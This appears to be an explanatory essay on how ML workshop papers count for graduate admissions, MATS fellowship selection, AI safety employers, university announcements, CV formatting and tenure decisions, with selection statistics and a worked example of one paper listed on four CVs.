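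A supervisor's letter can be just as strong if the workshop rejects the paper. It also helps an admissions reader tell a serious apprenticeship from a bought credential, which is a concern after Algoverse's 60 acceptances. An applicant choosing between two summer projects should usually take the one with closer supervision, even if the other seems more likely to get a paper accepted.

Many American programmes close applications in December. An applicant who submits to a NeurIPS workshop in August should hear by the end of September, in time to include the result. ICLR workshop decisions come around March, too late for that year's application, but a supervisor can still describe the project in a letter.

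### Fellowships and funders

MATS has published an unusually detailed account of how it selected fellows for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied, and MATS made about 120 offers. For empirical research, MATS used language models to grade each applicant's materials against a rubric. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked the candidates themselves.

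The formula has no separate term for publications. A paper would presumably help through the research-skills score, which MATS multiplied by 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. If scores run from 0 to 10, a physicist with an excellent but distant record might get 8 for research skills, which the multiplier reduces to 4.8. Someone with a 6 from a safety project would keep the full 6. A small, relevant workshop project could therefore help a career changer more than another good paper in their old field.

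Mentors have also tested applicants directly. For Winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show their progress. A workshop paper is useful preparation for a task like that but can't replace it.

Funders can't always wait for an acceptance either. In the same cohort, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research, for funding to continue their projects in the extension phase. It funded 30 (71%). Many reused parts of their MATS research plans, which explained the risk they were addressing, how their work might reduce it and what they would do next. Few could have had a workshop acceptance for the project by then, so the fund evidently backed people and plans before reviewers had judged the results.

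### Safety employers

Fellows believe that papers matter to employers. At the end of the Winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% still named their publication record as an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety research, making it the most common obstacle they named. The share had fallen during the programme, whereas it had risen in the previous summer's cohort.

The fellows' answers are good evidence of what worries them, but they may be wrong about what employers want. They also answered after only ten weeks of research, when most had not had time to publish. Their other answers included weak letters of recommendation, coding interviews and passing research labs' first CV screening. A publication could help them pass the CV screening, but not a coding interview.

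The mentors' ratings suggest that being able to publish isn't enough to get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab. They thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but that only 23 could get such an offer.

A newer survey suggests that many people find safety work without a publication. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and tabulated 106 responses. Of the 33 respondents in the two most recent groups, 12 reported a publication since MATS and six reported a paper at a top conference. The same table lists 32 of the 33 at an AI safety organisation.

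The employment figures should be read with caution. The table lists all 18 respondents in the latest group at frontier labs and 17 of them at safety organisations, so the categories must overlap. The accompanying text gives a lower range for safety employment, 50–80% or more across cohorts, but even at 50%, more people in those two groups would have safety jobs than publications. Alumni chose whether to respond, so successful ones are probably overrepresented, and recent fellows had little time to publish before the survey.

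When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some of the 30 may have meant that being at MATS strengthened their CV, with or without a paper. For a fellow who wants a safety job, the workshop paper is therefore one useful product of the project, alongside working code and a mentor who can recommend them.

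This evidence about employers is indirect because it all comes from fellows, mentors and alumni. An applicant would learn more by asking the organisation how it assesses candidates and whether it wants a paper, a code sample or a trial task.

### What institutions announce

Universities publicise workshop papers, even if their tenure committees give them little weight. The University of British Columbia's computer science department announced 18 papers at NeurIPS (UBC Computer Science, 2025) and 21 at ICLR (UBC Computer Science, 2026). The Munich Center for Machine Learning announced 88 at ICML (MCML, 2026).

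| Institution and conference | Total announced | Main conference | Workshops | Workshop share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC, NeurIPS 2025 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| UBC, ICLR 2026 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 57% |
| MCML, ICML 2026 | 88 | 72 | 16 | 18% |

MCML and UBC both count workshop papers separately from main-conference papers, and UBC names the workshop beside each paper. MCML gives the split directly under its headline. In its headline for ICLR 2026, UBC credits the department with publishing 21 papers at the conference. More than half were workshop papers, so this would mislead anyone who read only the headline, but UBC corrects it in the next line.

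UBC also counts each workshop paper once, although three of the 12 appeared at two workshops. Counting acceptances instead would have raised the workshop total to 15.

One assistant professor is a co-author of eight of the 12 papers, six of them at workshops that the professor helped to organise. ICLR allows this, but NeurIPS does not. At least some junior faculty evidently find workshops worth their time, regardless of the promotion rules.

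An announcement takes a university almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of how much the university values the work, but its format is still a good model for a CV.

### The same paper on four CVs

Imagine that an undergraduate, a third-year doctoral student, a former software engineer and an assistant professor write a four-page paper together. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepts it as a poster. All four could use this entry, under a heading such as "Workshop papers":

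> A. Rivera, B. Novak, C. Okafor and D. Weiss. "Do Deception Probes Survive Fine-Tuning?" Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026. Poster, 4 pages, peer-reviewed, non-archival.

Describing a workshop paper as "Accepted at ICML 2026" would mislead most readers. Listing it under "Conference publications" may also make a reader doubt the other entries.

Rivera, the undergraduate, is applying for a doctorate. The paper is good evidence of research experience, but the entry doesn't show what Rivera did. A short note such as "trained the probes and ran the repeat experiments" would help, and Weiss can confirm it in a letter. Rivera should also be ready to explain the weakest result in an interview.

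For Novak, the doctoral student, the paper's value depends on the university. It would not count towards the publication requirement at Lanzhou, and almost certainly not at Idaho State, but could become part of a thesis at NYU. It is probably most useful as a draft of something longer. If ICLR later accepts the full version, Novak should move the project to "Conference papers" and add the line "Earlier version at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2026" underneath, so that readers don't mistake the two versions for separate projects. Amato and colleagues recommend similar cross-references between preprints and their peer-reviewed versions.

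Okafor, the software engineer, is applying to a safety organisation and has no other research to show. The paper belongs near the top of the CV, with links to the text and code, which an employer can judge directly. Weiss would be a valuable referee for the application. If the four had written a position paper, they might have had no arXiv version to link to, since arXiv generally doesn't accept workshop review as sufficient for position papers.

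Weiss, the professor, already has main-conference papers, so the workshop paper adds little. In a tenure file, Weiss should mark the student co-authors, explain what "non-archival" means and mention the paper in the mentoring statement. Weiss would also need to include the reviews to claim it as a refereed publication at Colorado Springs. Weiss should check the citations a year later, because 30 from other researchers would make it a significant paper there.

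### Whether workshop papers should count for more

Supporters of more formal credit can point to replications, negative results and small follow-up studies, which are useful but get no credit under current rules and often seem too slight to main conferences. If universities give no credit for this work, professors will steer students towards larger projects, and results that other researchers rely on will go unchecked. Newcomers who have time for ten weeks of research but not a year will lose most. The CRA already wants committees to judge quality instead of counting archival papers, so a committee has no good reason to ignore an excellent four-page paper because it appeared at a workshop.

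Opponents of counting workshop papers towards tenure or a degree can reply that workshops are useful because little depends on them. Authors can present a puzzling result and admit they don't understand it. If acceptances counted, they would have reason to hide their doubts and submit as many papers as possible. Organisers would also need stricter reviews and an appeals process, with little time for either. And because the workshops are non-archival, people could get credit twice for the same work, once at the workshop and again at the conference.

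Amato and colleagues give this second argument some support. They suggest that counting publications may have contributed to predatory journals, groups of reviewers who secretly favour one another's papers, and researchers splitting their work into small increments. Workshops have short papers and high acceptance rates, so they would be easy to exploit in the same ways.

The case against automatic credit is stronger, but it doesn't justify ignoring the work. A committee can read the paper and give the candidate credit for a good experiment, whether or not a workshop accepted it. Colorado Springs's citation rule is quicker to apply, but citations take time to accumulate, and CSRankings doesn't use them because groups of researchers can inflate them by citing one another. Reading takes longer than counting, and nobody will do it for 500 applicants, but a committee can read a four-page paper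 from each of ten shortlisted candidates in an afternoon.
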